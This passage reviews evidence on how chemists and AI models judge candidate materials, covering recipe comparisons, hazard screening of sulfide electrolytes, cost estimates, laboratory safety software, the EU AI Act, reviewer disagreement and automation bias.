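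Sometimes a known compound reveals a mistake in a screen's results. In *ML-guided screening of chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials*, Garzón, Himanen and colleagues (2026) looked for sulfides and selenides with the perovskite structure and cut 1,392 compositions to 54. Several of the 54 are known perovskites, but one is SrSnS₃, which chemists have reported with a different structure.

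### Recipes from a chemist and a language model

Bassen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between human and machine judgement of synthesis. They chose 21 targets from the Ruddlesden-Popper family, layered oxides in which slabs of perovskite alternate with layers structured like rock salt. Chemists had already made 12, and nobody had reported the other nine. For each target, a chemist and a language model each wrote a recipe. The laboratory followed each recipe twice and checked the products by X-ray diffraction. If both planners failed, both received the results and tried again.

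| Targets | Chemist's recipes | Language model's recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Known, round one | 83% ± 8% | 75% ± 9% |
| Unknown, round one | 17% ± 9% | 22% ± 10% |
| Known, round two | 79% ± 8% | 71% ± 9% |
| Unknown, round two | 22% ± 7% | 14% ± 6% |

The uncertainties are one standard error. The second-round figures appear to include the first round. For example, 79% and 71% fit 22 and 20 successes in 28 trials, which would be the original 24 plus two repeats for each of the two known compounds that both planners had missed. So the lower rates don't mean that feedback did harm. Both planners made one of those two compounds, La₄Ni₃O₁₀, on the second attempt.

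Bassen and colleagues conclude that people and language models perform similarly, but their results are also consistent with a sizeable gap. In round one, the chemist led by eight percentage points on known targets, with a standard error of about 12 points on the difference, so the chemist's true lead could be 30 points, or the model could be 15 points ahead. The real uncertainty is larger, because two trials of the same recipe aren't independent. Bassen wrote all the human recipes, so the comparison is with only one chemist.

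The definition of success was also generous. A known target counted as a success if diffraction detected any of it, even when most of the powder was something else. An unknown target counted if the pattern showed signs of any new phase, intended or not. The signs of new phases came from attempts at Ba₂CeO₄ and Ba₂TbO₄, and the team hasn't determined the structures of those products.

Some of the known targets were too easy to show a difference between the chemist and the model. For BaCeO₃, the chemist suggested firing in oxygen at up to 1,000 °C and the model suggested air at 1,200 to 1,400 °C, and both recipes gave a pure product. LaNiO₃ was harder because its nickel needs extra oxygen. The chemist succeeded with a recently developed molten-salt method, while the model's conventional recipe failed.

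The study's main discovery was an accident. In round two, the chemist tried to grow crystals of Ba₂TbO₄ in molten salt, using a platinum crucible. The barium carbonate instead reacted with the crucible and produced Ba₃PtO₅, a compound with a new structure type containing chains of linked octahedra. Bassen and colleagues credit the collaboration between people and the model, but the crucible was part of the chemist's recipe. A careful reviewer might have objected to the crucible, and the laboratory would have missed the discovery.

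The second laboratory study compares recipes for the same target, which removes the question of whether the target can exist. Van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, fired each of eight oxides in 30 ways and measured how much of the target each sample contained. They then showed the language model GPT-5.6-Sol two recipes at a time and asked which would give the purer product. It was right 72% of the time overall, 78% for known targets and 62% for three that nobody had reported. With so few targets, the difference could be due to chance.

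The model relied mainly on temperature. When the team hid the target and the ingredients, accuracy fell only to 68%, but hiding the temperatures cut it by about 14 percentage points. A simple rule that ranked recipes by highest temperature, then longest duration, ordered them about as well overall and was better at putting the best ones near the top. The rule failed badly on one oxide that formed only at low temperature, where the language model still did better than chance. So the model seems to use some chemistry, but not much. The team didn't ask any chemists to judge the same pairs.

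Language models do much worse when they have to invent both the material and the recipe. In the test by Discovered Materials, only one of more than 500 computed finds came with a plausible route. The grader judged that a reviewer would not attempt 81% of the recipes from GPT-5.6 Sol, 88% from Claude Fable 5, 96% from Claude Opus 5 and all of those from Kimi K3. The most common fault was that the recipe had no reasonable way to form the desired phase.

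However, a language model made those judgments on paper. The specialists who wrote the criteria also checked its grading, and the company reports that the model's verdicts correlate with those of human reviewers, but doesn't say how closely. A rejected recipe also doesn't prove that the material is impossible to make. The task was harder than Bassen's, because it involved depositing thin films of unfamiliar materials instead of heating powders from a well-studied family.

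Better data may help AI judge whether a candidate can be made. Pires and colleagues gave a language-model agent a table of 17.4 billion calculated reactions and asked for a new solar-cell material. The agent dropped SrSnS₂ because its best route would release only 6 meV per atom, too little to stop strontium and tin from mixing at random. It chose Sr₂ZnP₂ instead and specified the ingredients, temperatures and a crucible that wouldn't react. Without the table and the practical notes that came with it, the same agent picked another compound and took its recipe largely from the literature. The agent ran only once under each condition, and nobody has tested the plans in a laboratory.

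### Where models match experts, and where nobody knows

Models are now at least as good as individual experts at recognising formulas that resemble known materials, and they are much faster. They can also draft a first recipe for a known oxide about as well as one experienced chemist, within a wide margin of error. In both cases, the model's output depends heavily on what chemists have already done. A reviewer can therefore reasonably let a model do the first sort and suggest the starting recipe.

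The harder judgement comes after that, when every remaining candidate looks reasonable and scores well. None of these studies asked experts to predict which shortlisted candidates would form, then tried to make both the ones they accepted and the ones they rejected. It is therefore unknown whether experts still add anything at that point, or whether a model could predict this better.

Van Tilborg's team could answer part of the question without new syntheses. The 240 syntheses are finished and most of the targets are still secret, so chemists could judge the same pairs of recipes that the language model judged.

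## Screening for hazard, cost and laboratory feasibility

A recipe that would probably work may still be too dangerous, too expensive or impossible with the laboratory's equipment. Reviewers have to check the target and the route separately for hazards, because either can be dangerous when the other is safe. For example, barium titanate is a fairly harmless ceramic, but a chemist could try to make it from barium metal, which reacts violently with water.

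### A sulfide electrolyte, from ingredients to waste

Suppose a model's top candidate is a new solid electrolyte similar to Li₃PS₄, a known compound of lithium, phosphorus and sulfur. Battery researchers like these sulfides because many of them conduct lithium well and are soft enough to press into a dense layer. Their main drawback is that they react with moisture in the air. If the reaction goes to completion, it is:

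Li₃PS₄ + 4 H₂O → Li₃PO₄ + 4 H₂S

Hydrogen sulfide (H₂S) is a toxic gas that smells of rotten eggs. The smell is a poor warning because the gas deadens the sense of smell at about 100 parts per million. NIOSH, the US workplace health agency, treats that concentration as immediately dangerous.

One gram of Li₃PS₄ could release about 0.54 litres of hydrogen sulfide. If the gas spread evenly through a small laboratory of 50 cubic metres, its concentration would be about 11 ppm, slightly above the EU's short-term exposure limit of 10 ppm. A 50-gram batch could raise it to more than 500 ppm. Real releases are usually slower and smaller, since humid air reacts with the powder gradually and ventilation removes some of the gas. Even so, the potential release grows with batch size, so a reviewer's approval of one gram does not cover a 50-gram batch.

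The reviewer then goes through the route:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Lithium sulfide and phosphorus pentasulfide also release hydrogen sulfide in moist air, and the second catches fire easily | Weigh them in a sealed box filled with argon |
| Milling | Fine dust, heat and pressure build up in a closed jar | Mill small batches with pauses, and open the jar under argon |
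| Heating | Sulfur boils at 445 °C, so a sealed glass tube can burst | Avoid excess sulfur and shield the furnace |
| Intermediates | Half-reacted powder may react with water faster than the finished product | Handle it as carefully as the ingredients |
| Decomposition | Air leaking into the hot sample can produce sulfur dioxide, another toxic gas | Heat under inert gas, with extraction |
| Measurement | An ordinary diffraction holder exposes the powder to air | Use an airtight holder |
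| Waste | Washing tools with water or acid can release the gas all at once | Keep the waste separate and treat it slowly in a fume hood |

Waste is easy to forget, and the person who washes the tools may never have seen the review.

A filter that bans toxic elements would miss all of this, because lithium, phosphorus and sulfur would normally pass. Prein and colleagues' rules would have removed the candidate, but only because the team kept to oxides. A formula doesn't give the batch size, the starting materials or the furnace temperature, and it may not even show how toxic the finished compound is. Barium chloride is poisonous because it dissolves easily in water, but barium sulfate barely dissolves, so doctors can give it to patients to swallow before X-rays.

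### What a ban on elements removes

Element bans can also exclude materials that would have worked. In the ElementsClaw search for superconductors, the user's instruction to remove radioactive and toxic elements cut the list by almost a third, from 246 structures to 166. The team did not check later whether any of the removed structures would have worked.

A filter against toxic elements could cause a serious loss in superconductivity research. The cuprate with the highest critical temperature at ordinary pressure, about 134 K, contains mercury. In other fields, manufacturers use a lead compound in ultrasound scanners and a cadmium compound in solar panels. The filter would have rejected all three materials before anyone looked at them.

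Banning an element is still sensible when the laboratory lacks the licence or equipment to handle it, as most do for plutonium. A ban may also be reasonable when thousands of other good candidates remain and the furnace holds only 24 samples. In other cases, the filter could flag the element and let a person decide based on its chemical form and the amount needed, since a few milligrams of an insoluble lead compound are much less hazardous than a kilogram of a soluble one.

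### Why hazard stays out of the score

Teams often combine several criteria into one weighted score. The invented candidates below show what can happen when safety is one of those criteria. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 1, and the last two columns give the total under two sets of weights, listed in the order performance, safety and affordability.

| Candidate | Performance | Safety | Affordability | Weights 60/20/20 | Weights 40/40/20 |
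|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, excellent but likely to release a toxic gas that the laboratory can't contain | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| B, very good but needs an argon box | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| C, harmless but poor | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The first set of weights ranks A, the dangerous candidate, first. Doubling the weight on safety puts the harmless but nearly useless candidate first. Most chemists would choose B. If the team vetoes A and then ranks the other two only on performance and affordability, B scores much higher.

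Engineers who design automated laboratories write safety limits in the same way. In *Safe-SDL*, a state x of the laboratory, meaning its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and so on, counts as safe only if it satisfies every limit:

hⱼ(x) ≥ 0 for every j

Each h measures the margin left before one limit. A large pressure margin can't make up for a negative temperature margin, though it could in a weighted sum.

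Cost and convenience can stay in a candidate's score because a good enough result can justify an expensive or awkward experiment. Many hazards can be scored the same way once the laboratory controls them. For example, an argon glovebox can make a sulfide safe enough to handle, and the reviewer can then count the cost of the box and the extra hours against the candidate. The veto applies to the risk that remains, so a reviewer who would reject a candidate today may only need to defer it until a gas detector arrives.

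### What a gram costs, and what a product would cost

The first step in estimating cost is to multiply the price of each element by its share of the compound's mass:

element cost per kilogram = Σ wᵢpᵢ, with wᵢ = nᵢMᵢ / M

Here pᵢ is the price per kilogram of element i, nᵢ is the number of its atoms in the formula, Mᵢ is its atomic mass and M is the mass of the whole formula. Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂, a sulfide electrolyte that contains germanium, is a good test. The prices below are round figures for illustration. Germanium's price has ranged from about $1,000 to $5,000 per kilogram since 2020, so a real review needs that week's quotation.

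| Element | Share of mass | Assumed price per kg | Cost per kg of electrolyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 11.8% | $80 | $9.40 |
| Germanium | 12.3% | $3,000 | $370 |
| Phosphorus | 10.5% | $4 | $0.40 |
| Sulfur | 65.4% | $0.20 | $0.10 |

Germanium makes up an eighth of this electrolyte's mass and 97% of its cost. If an electric car needed 40 kg of the electrolyte, the germanium alone would cost about $14,800, probably more than a whole conventional battery pack. A million such cars would need about 4,900 tonnes of germanium, and the world refines very roughly 200 tonnes a year.

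A two-gram test sample contains about 75 cents' worth of germanium. Even if a supplier charged 20 times as much for a small bottle of a pure germanium compound, the germanium would cost $15, while the laboratory run often costs hundreds of dollars.

Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂ was worth testing even though germanium makes it too expensive for car batteries. The compound, reported in 2011, showed that a solid could conduct lithium about as well as the liquids in ordinary batteries. Other chemists then made versions with tin or silicon in place of germanium. At $40 per kilogram, tin adds about $7.50 to the cost of a kilogram of electrolyte. A strict price filter would have rejected the original compound, and chemists might then not have thought of the cheaper versions.

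The element cost is only a lower limit. A fuller estimate is:

cost per kilogram = Σ wᵢpᵢqᵢ / Y + processing

The factor qᵢ is the markup for buying the element in the purity and chemical form the recipe needs, and Y is the share of material that survives the process. The markup can easily exceed all the other costs. At the price above, a kilogram of lithium sulfide contains about $24 worth of lithium, but battery-grade lithium sulfide has often sold for hundreds of dollars per kilogram. Processing costs would include the dry rooms a factory needs to keep moisture away from a sulfide.

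An affordable element can still be risky if almost all of it comes from one country. A common measure of this concentration is the sum of the squares of each country's share of production. If five countries each supply 20%, the result is 0.20. If one supplies 80% and two others 10% each, it is 0.66. Germanium's supply is also risky. China is the largest producer and restricted exports in 2023, and much of the supply is a by-product of zinc refining, so production doesn't rise quickly when the price does.

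Testing a candidate also takes furnace time, even when only a gram is made. The furnace that Prein and colleagues used held 12 samples at once, so a candidate that needs its own temperature schedule may take the place of 12 others. At the 15.6% precision of the illustrative reviewers described earlier, those 12 would yield almost two successes on average. Even if the lone candidate were certain to work, it would have to be worth nearly twice as much as an ordinary success to justify the space.

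### Whether software can spot the hazards

Because a language model can read a recipe in seconds, researchers may want to use one for hazard review. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on laboratory safety with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% on identifying hazards. The models were weaker in chemistry, and giving them reference material often made their answers worse.

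Those results come from models released in early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and newer ones may do much better. A more recent test, *LABSHIELD* (2026), still found a gap between knowing the rules and applying them. The 32 models it evaluated scored an average of 32% lower on safety tasks in laboratory scenes than on multiple-choice questions. However, it is a test for robots, and part of the difficulty is seeing things such as transparent glassware, which a model doesn't need to do when it reviews a written recipe.

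Even a 70% detection rate would be far too low for a system working alone. If it had a 70% chance of catching each of the seven problems in the sulfide table, and its misses were independent, it would find all seven only 8% of the time. As a second check with its own veto, the same system could raise the share of hazards caught from 90% with a human reviewer alone to 97%, if its misses are independent of the reviewer's. A laboratory can therefore take the software's warnings seriously without assuming that unflagged candidates are safe.

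Fixed rules are more predictable than a language model. *Safe-SDL* describes ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and looks up explosive hazards before it plans a synthesis. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) applies the limits from *Safe-SDL* in a simulation before the experiment. Its software rejects reagent combinations that could react dangerously and robot movements that could cause a collision.

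Such rules should work well for familiar chemicals. They would be less dependable for the sulfide, because the water that reacts with it comes from the air and wouldn't appear in a list of reagents. New chemistry is also a problem for the simulations. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, a planner tries to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, so the software blocks the command, and the planner spreads the addition over 30 minutes. That prediction requires data on how much heat the reaction releases. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that for new reactions, the laboratory may have to assume the worst until it has measurements.

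Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, tested a tool that checks every command against rules such as "never move the arm into a device whose door is closed". They worked with a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, where the glass door of a powder dispenser had broken because programmers forgot the command to open it. On a mock-up of the laboratory, a collaborator deliberately added mistakes to the experiment scripts that a careless beginner might make. The tool caught every mistake involving a door but missed a collision between two robot arms. The arms came from different makers, and converting their positions to a shared coordinate system left an average error of 3 cm. The team's solution was to let only one arm move at a time or to keep each in its own space.

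Wattoo and colleagues also point out that stopping isn't always safe. If a robotic arm halts while holding a volatile chemical, someone could walk into it.

Other systems monitor the laboratory during the experiment. *Chemist Eye* uses cameras and a model that interprets images to look for fires and people without protective equipment. In a laboratory with three mobile robots, it reached 88% on spotting possible hazards and 95% on deciding what to do. But Lee and colleagues report that most automated laboratories still can't handle a safety incident without people, and they know of none that can clean up a spill. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a spill or a jam at night in the A-Lab stops the work and sends a message to a sleeping graduate student. This is fine for a jammed rack, but with a sulfide spill it would be much better if someone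 had considered the gas before approving the run.

Published accident records are too sparse to show which of these measures helps most. *Safe-SDL* lists overheating reactions, robot collisions and mixtures of incompatible chemicals among the incidents in automated laboratories, but gives no dates, places or totals. The broken door, which was caused by a programming mistake, is better documented. Neither source describes an injury that began with a model's choice of material, but with so few public reports, this is only weak evidence that such injuries are rare.

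### Misuse

Some candidates are dangerous mainly because they could be misused. A search for new molecules or energetic solids could turn up a potent poison or an explosive, even if that was not the goal. A materials chemist may recognise the problem but is rarely the right person to settle it. Reviewers usually stop work on the candidate and refer it to the institution's safety committee or its security and export-control staff. Governments separately license work with explosives and certain toxic chemicals.

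Lists of controlled chemicals help with known threats, but they won't cover a new compound unless they include its whole chemical family. A laboratory also can't assume that its language model will refuse a harmful request. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes models' resistance to scientifically sophisticated misuse as underexplored.

### What the law requires

Ordinary workplace safety law applies to a candidate whether a chemist or a model proposed it. In the United States, the federal laboratory standard requires employers to have a written chemical hygiene plan that specifies which operations need advance approval. Under the same standard, if a laboratory makes a compound of known composition for its own use, the employer must determine whether it is hazardous. If a by-product's composition is unknown, the employer must assume it is hazardous. EU law requires employers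 to assess the risks of a new activity with hazardous chemicals, and to put precautions in place, before the work starts.

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight probably does not cover a model that ranks crystals for testing. The rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use, but it applies only to high-risk AI. That category includes systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, border control and critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain regulated products.

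The Act doesn't apply to many such models. Article 2(6), in the copy kept by ETO AGORA, exempts AI that people build and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The European Union's July 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not this paragraph. The word "sole" means that a general-purpose chatbot isn't exempt just because a chemist uses it to check a recipe, although that use alone wouldn't make it high-risk either.

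Software that keeps a robot from hitting people is a harder case. The amended Act defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on the product. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendment removed machinery from the list of products subject to the full rules and left its AI requirements to separate legislation. The amendment also delayed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for product safety components.

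The laboratory's duties still apply in full under the research exemption. The Act's explanatory text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that research should still follow recognised professional standards and other applicable EU law. For most materials projects, the legal reason to have a competent person examine the sulfide recipe therefore comes from chemical safety law, and would be the same without AI.

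## Bias, disagreement and deference to the model

Competent reviewers can still make predictable mistakes. Chemists tend to prefer what they already know, they often disagree with one another, and they may trust a model's score too much or too little. Most of the evidence comes from drug research or general studies of people working with AI, but the best study of chemists' preference for the familiar comes from inorganic chemistry.

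### The pull of familiar ingredients

Some metal oxides crystallise around an amine, a small nitrogen-containing organic molecule that acts as a template. A different amine can give a very different structure, so chemists looking for new structures should try many amines, but they tend to reuse the same ones. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) counted 415 amines in 5,010 published structures. Seventy of the amines (17%) accounted for 79% of the structures.

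To test whether the popular amines work better, the team chose 55 amines that anyone can buy, 27 of them popular and 28 rare in the database or missing from it. Prices didn't differ significantly between the two groups. A program drew ten random combinations of acidity and quantity for each amine, and the team ran 548 experiments in all. The students who ran the reactions and graded the crystals didn't know which amines were popular.

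At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that chemists favour the popular amines because they work better.

The laboratory's old notebooks showed a similar habit. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, almost all at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH.

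Jia and colleagues then trained one group of models on the students' reactions and another on the random ones. Both training sets covered the same 37 amines and included failed reactions. They tested how well the models predicted the outcomes of 110 new reactions with 11 amines that were in neither training set.

| | Best model trained on human choices | Best model trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
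| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Share of the successful reactions it identified | 46% | 85% |
| Amines for which it found a working reaction, out of the seven that had one | 5 | 7 |

Only 41 of the 110 reactions succeeded, so predicting failure every time would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on human choices did little better. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The human-trained model predicted that all 23 would fail, and it was wrong about 16 of them.

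The comparison somewhat favours random data, because the team also chose the test reactions at random. A follow-up experiment compared the models more evenly, using 100 more reactions for which only one of the two had predicted success. For two amines, each model had made such predictions, and the human-trained model was right for 16 of 20 reactions, while the randomly trained model was right for 12 of 20. For six other amines, only the randomly trained model had made such predictions, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. The human choices had produced a model that was reliable close to familiar conditions but missed successful reactions elsewhere.

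The study covers one family of reactions, and the people in it were choosing conditions rather than reviewing a model's shortlist. So it doesn't show that reviewers reject good candidates because they look unfamiliar, though the experts in the SynthNN quiz did worse on compounds of d- and f-block elements. A choice can also be popular for a good reason. Jia and colleagues give the example of polyethylene glycol, which appears in 36% of the recipes in a database of protein crystals but works 59% of the time, so crystallographers arguably use it too little.

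The team tested structured randomness as a remedy. A chemist lists the options, removes those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and lets a program draw at random from the rest. Human knowledge still matters, because people set the limits and the program drew most often from near the published values. In this one family, the random experiments were at least as successful as human choices and much more useful for training a model. After the hazard veto, a team could use the same method to pick a few rejected candidates to make, as suggested earlier for the OLED search.

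### Disagreement between chemists, and with themselves

The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe (2015) describes the usual way of reviewing a list of molecules, "Let the chemists look it over", as "a bit mystical". Drug companies have measured what happens when several chemists review the same list.

The best-known experiment took place in 2002 at the drug company Pharmacia, which was reviewing about 22,000 compounds for its collection (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004, *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*). The organisers split the compounds into 11 lists of about 2,000 and secretly added the same 250 compounds to every list. A very experienced senior chemist had already rejected all 250. Thirteen chemists took part, and most reviewed two lists, so they saw the hidden compounds twice.

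Chemists who shared the senior chemist's standards would have rejected all 250 compounds. But when one chemist rejected a compound, another rejected it only 24% of the time, according to *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity* (Ertl and Schuffenhauer, 2009). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many compounds each chemist rejected, because chemists who each rejected a random 24% of the list would produce the same overlap. Still, the result is worrying for a company that lets one person review each list. Lajiness and colleagues point out that when a chemist removes a compound, similar compounds are effectively removed from consideration too.

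A later experiment shows more clearly how often chemists contradict themselves. For *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012), Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues asked 19 chemists to pick promising starting points for drugs from about 4,000 small molecules. The chemists reviewed the molecules in eight batches of 500, and 227 molecules appeared in more than one batch. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the similarity between a chemist's own sets of choices averaged 0.52, while the similarity between different chemists' choices averaged 0.28.

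Two people who each accepted half the molecules by tossing a coin would score about 0.33. For a chemist who accepts about half, a score of 0.52 means reversing roughly one verdict in three on a second look. The score of 0.28 between chemists is no better than the coin tosses, partly because they accepted very different shares of the molecules, from 7% to 97%.

Much of that spread came from how the chemists understood the task. Those who said they were picking only the best molecules accepted 13% on average, while those who said they were removing only the worst accepted 61%. A team could probably avoid some of this disagreement by telling reviewers how many candidates the laboratory can make.

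At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the molecules. They agreed that 7% were bad and 1% were good, even though the average chemist accepted 45%. Group review may therefore be better at finding candidates to reject than at finding the best ones.

The chemists were also poor at explaining their choices. They reported considering about eight properties each, but the researchers could usually reproduce the chemists' choices with models that used one or two. One chemist's selections depended mainly on the size of the molecule, which the chemist hadn't mentioned. A reviewer may therefore give a sincere written reason that leaves out what drove the verdict.

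#### The nearest evidence from materials

Two studies have measured disagreement in materials work, though neither used a shortlist of crystals. In *Materials Precursor Score*, Bennett, Szczypiński and colleagues (2021) asked three experienced chemists whether they could make one gram of a given molecule in under five steps. The molecules were building blocks of porous organic cages, which are hollow molecules that can trap gases. Each judgement took about 20 seconds. The chemists agreed 73% of the time on the 1,667 molecules that more than one of them judged.

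That sounds respectable, but most of the answers were "no", so the chemists would often have agreed by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One chemist answered "yes" for 11% of molecules, and the other two for 33% and 36%. If those rates also held for the shared molecules, chance would produce 55% to 63% agreement, which makes kappa roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Bennett and colleagues doubt that the 11% reflects a stricter standard, because the chemists judged few of the same molecules. However, the software showed each chemist randomly chosen molecules, and a threefold gap over hundreds of molecules is unlikely to be luck.

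Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, asked eight materials scientists to rate 20 recipes written by language models. The raters spent an average of 23 minutes on each recipe. They measured the reliability of the panel's average score, where 1 means that the scores varied only because the recipes differed. Reliability was 0.80 for whether the raw materials were suitable, but −0.58 for whether a laboratory could realistically carry out the recipe. A negative value means, in effect, that the average carried no reliable information about which recipes were more feasible.

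The three raters who were most confident on average did much better on feasibility, at 0.70. On raw materials they seemed to do worse than the full panel, at 0.61, but that is only because a smaller panel gives a less reliable average. For a panel of k people with reliability R, the reliability of one typical member is:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This gives about 0.33 for one member of the full panel and 0.34 for one of the confident three, so there was no real difference on raw materials. The feasibility result is more interesting, but the three worked at the same institution and may have agreed partly because they shared its equipment and habits. Nobody carried out the recipes, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

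Neither study tested whether a reviewer would give the same answer twice. Materials research has no equivalent of the figures from drug research on reviewers contradicting themselves.

#### Averages and pairs

The simplest remedy for disagreement is to average several people's scores. Ertl and Schuffenhauer asked nine chemists to rate how difficult 40 molecules would be to make, from 1 to 10. For a few molecules, some scores differed by six points or more. The typical spread was 1.23 points. The uncertainty of an average is this spread divided by the square root of the number of raters, so it is 1.23 / √9 = 0.41 for nine chemists and 0.87 for two. Averaging can't remove a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for familiar amines.

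Another remedy is to ask chemists which of two molecules is better. Nobody then has to set a threshold for "good", which avoids one chemist accepting 7% and another 97%. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) collected over 5,000 such choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. In trial rounds, chemists agreed with their own earlier choices with a kappa of about 0.6. Agreement between chemists was weaker, with a kappa of 0.40 in one round and 0.32 in the other.

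The chemists were fairly consistent, but they still had different tastes. Choung and colleagues didn't ask the same chemists to rate the same molecules on an ordinary scale, so it's hard to say how much comparing pairs helped. A model could still learn something from the chemists' choices. Its score for predicting which molecule in a pair a chemist had preferred rose from 0.60 when trained on 1,000 pairs to 0.74 with 5,000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

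### Seeing the model's score first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for other evidence. The opposite mistake, often called algorithm aversion, is to dismiss a suggestion because it came from a computer. Reviewers can make either mistake, but seeing the model's score before they form an opinion probably encourages automation bias.

Suppose a chemist estimates the chance that each of three candidates will work, and would rank them in the opposite order to the model if its scores were hidden. When the chemist can see the scores, each estimate moves two-thirds of the way towards the model's score for that candidate.

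| Candidate | Model's score | Chemist's unaided estimate | Chemist's estimate after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The chemist now ranks the candidates exactly as the model did. If the laboratory makes every candidate with an estimate of at least 0.5, it will make A, which the chemist would otherwise have rejected. Anyone reading the record later could easily mistake the chemist's agreement with the model for independent support.

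The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much materials chemists shift their judgments toward a model's predictions. The chemists who voted on OLED molecules saw the predicted properties beside each drawing, so their votes may partly reflect the predictions. The project had no comparison group of chemists who saw only the drawings.

#### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people with AI. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

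| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The relative skill of the person and the AI matters. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In the same set, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

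In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as they normally do in expert review. Judging a candidate also means choosing between fixed options, the type of task with the worse results. But individual experiments varied enormously around the average. The participants included crowdworkers, students and doctors, and the AI systems are now old.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is also demanding, because a laboratory has to know which is better before it can choose, and in materials discovery it usually doesn't. If the only realistic alternative is people working alone, the +0.64 may be more relevant. If the alternative is to make the model's top candidates without review, the laboratory needs to know how well those would do, which the campaigns described earlier didn't test.

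The results suggest giving experts more say over some parts of a review than others. A model did better than individual experts at recognising the formulas of compounds that chemists had already made, so letting one expert overrule it on that question may well make the result worse. People are probably still better at judging whether their own furnace can handle the recipe.

#### What might reduce deference

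Designers often try to prevent blind trust in a model by showing its confidence or explaining its suggestions. Neither made a significant difference on average in the meta-analysis, so showing a margin of error on the OLED ballot might not have changed many votes.

Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better, looks more promising. Only three of the experiments tried this. Their pooled result was +0.22, but the true value could plausibly lie between −0.42 and +0.87.

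An obvious precaution is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the model's score. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't analyse the effect of this order, and no materials campaign described here has tested it, but it takes little effort and at least preserves the chemist's unaided opinion.

The natural remedy for reviewers' distrust of the model is to hide where a proposal came from. Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, with an AI system that plans how to build complicated organic molecules. In a blinded assessment, expert chemists judged its key steps comparable to those in published human syntheses. There was no second group who knew the source, so the result can't show how much prejudice the blinding removed. It also doesn't show that the steps would work. In a materials review, everyone knows that the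 model proposed the shortlist, but a team could get some of the same benefit by mixing in a few unlabelled suggestions from chemists.

### The study that nobody should cite

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", which seemed to provide the evidence that is missing from materials work. He claimed to have followed the introduction of an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the headline claims as 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. He also claimed that scientists' skill at judging the AI's suggestions drove the gains, with the best judges benefiting most.

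MIT investigated the research after people raised concerns about it. In its statement *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in a footnote of the paper, said in the same statement that nobody should rely on its findings. The preprint server that hosted the paper later removed it, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's podcast episode about the study, *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

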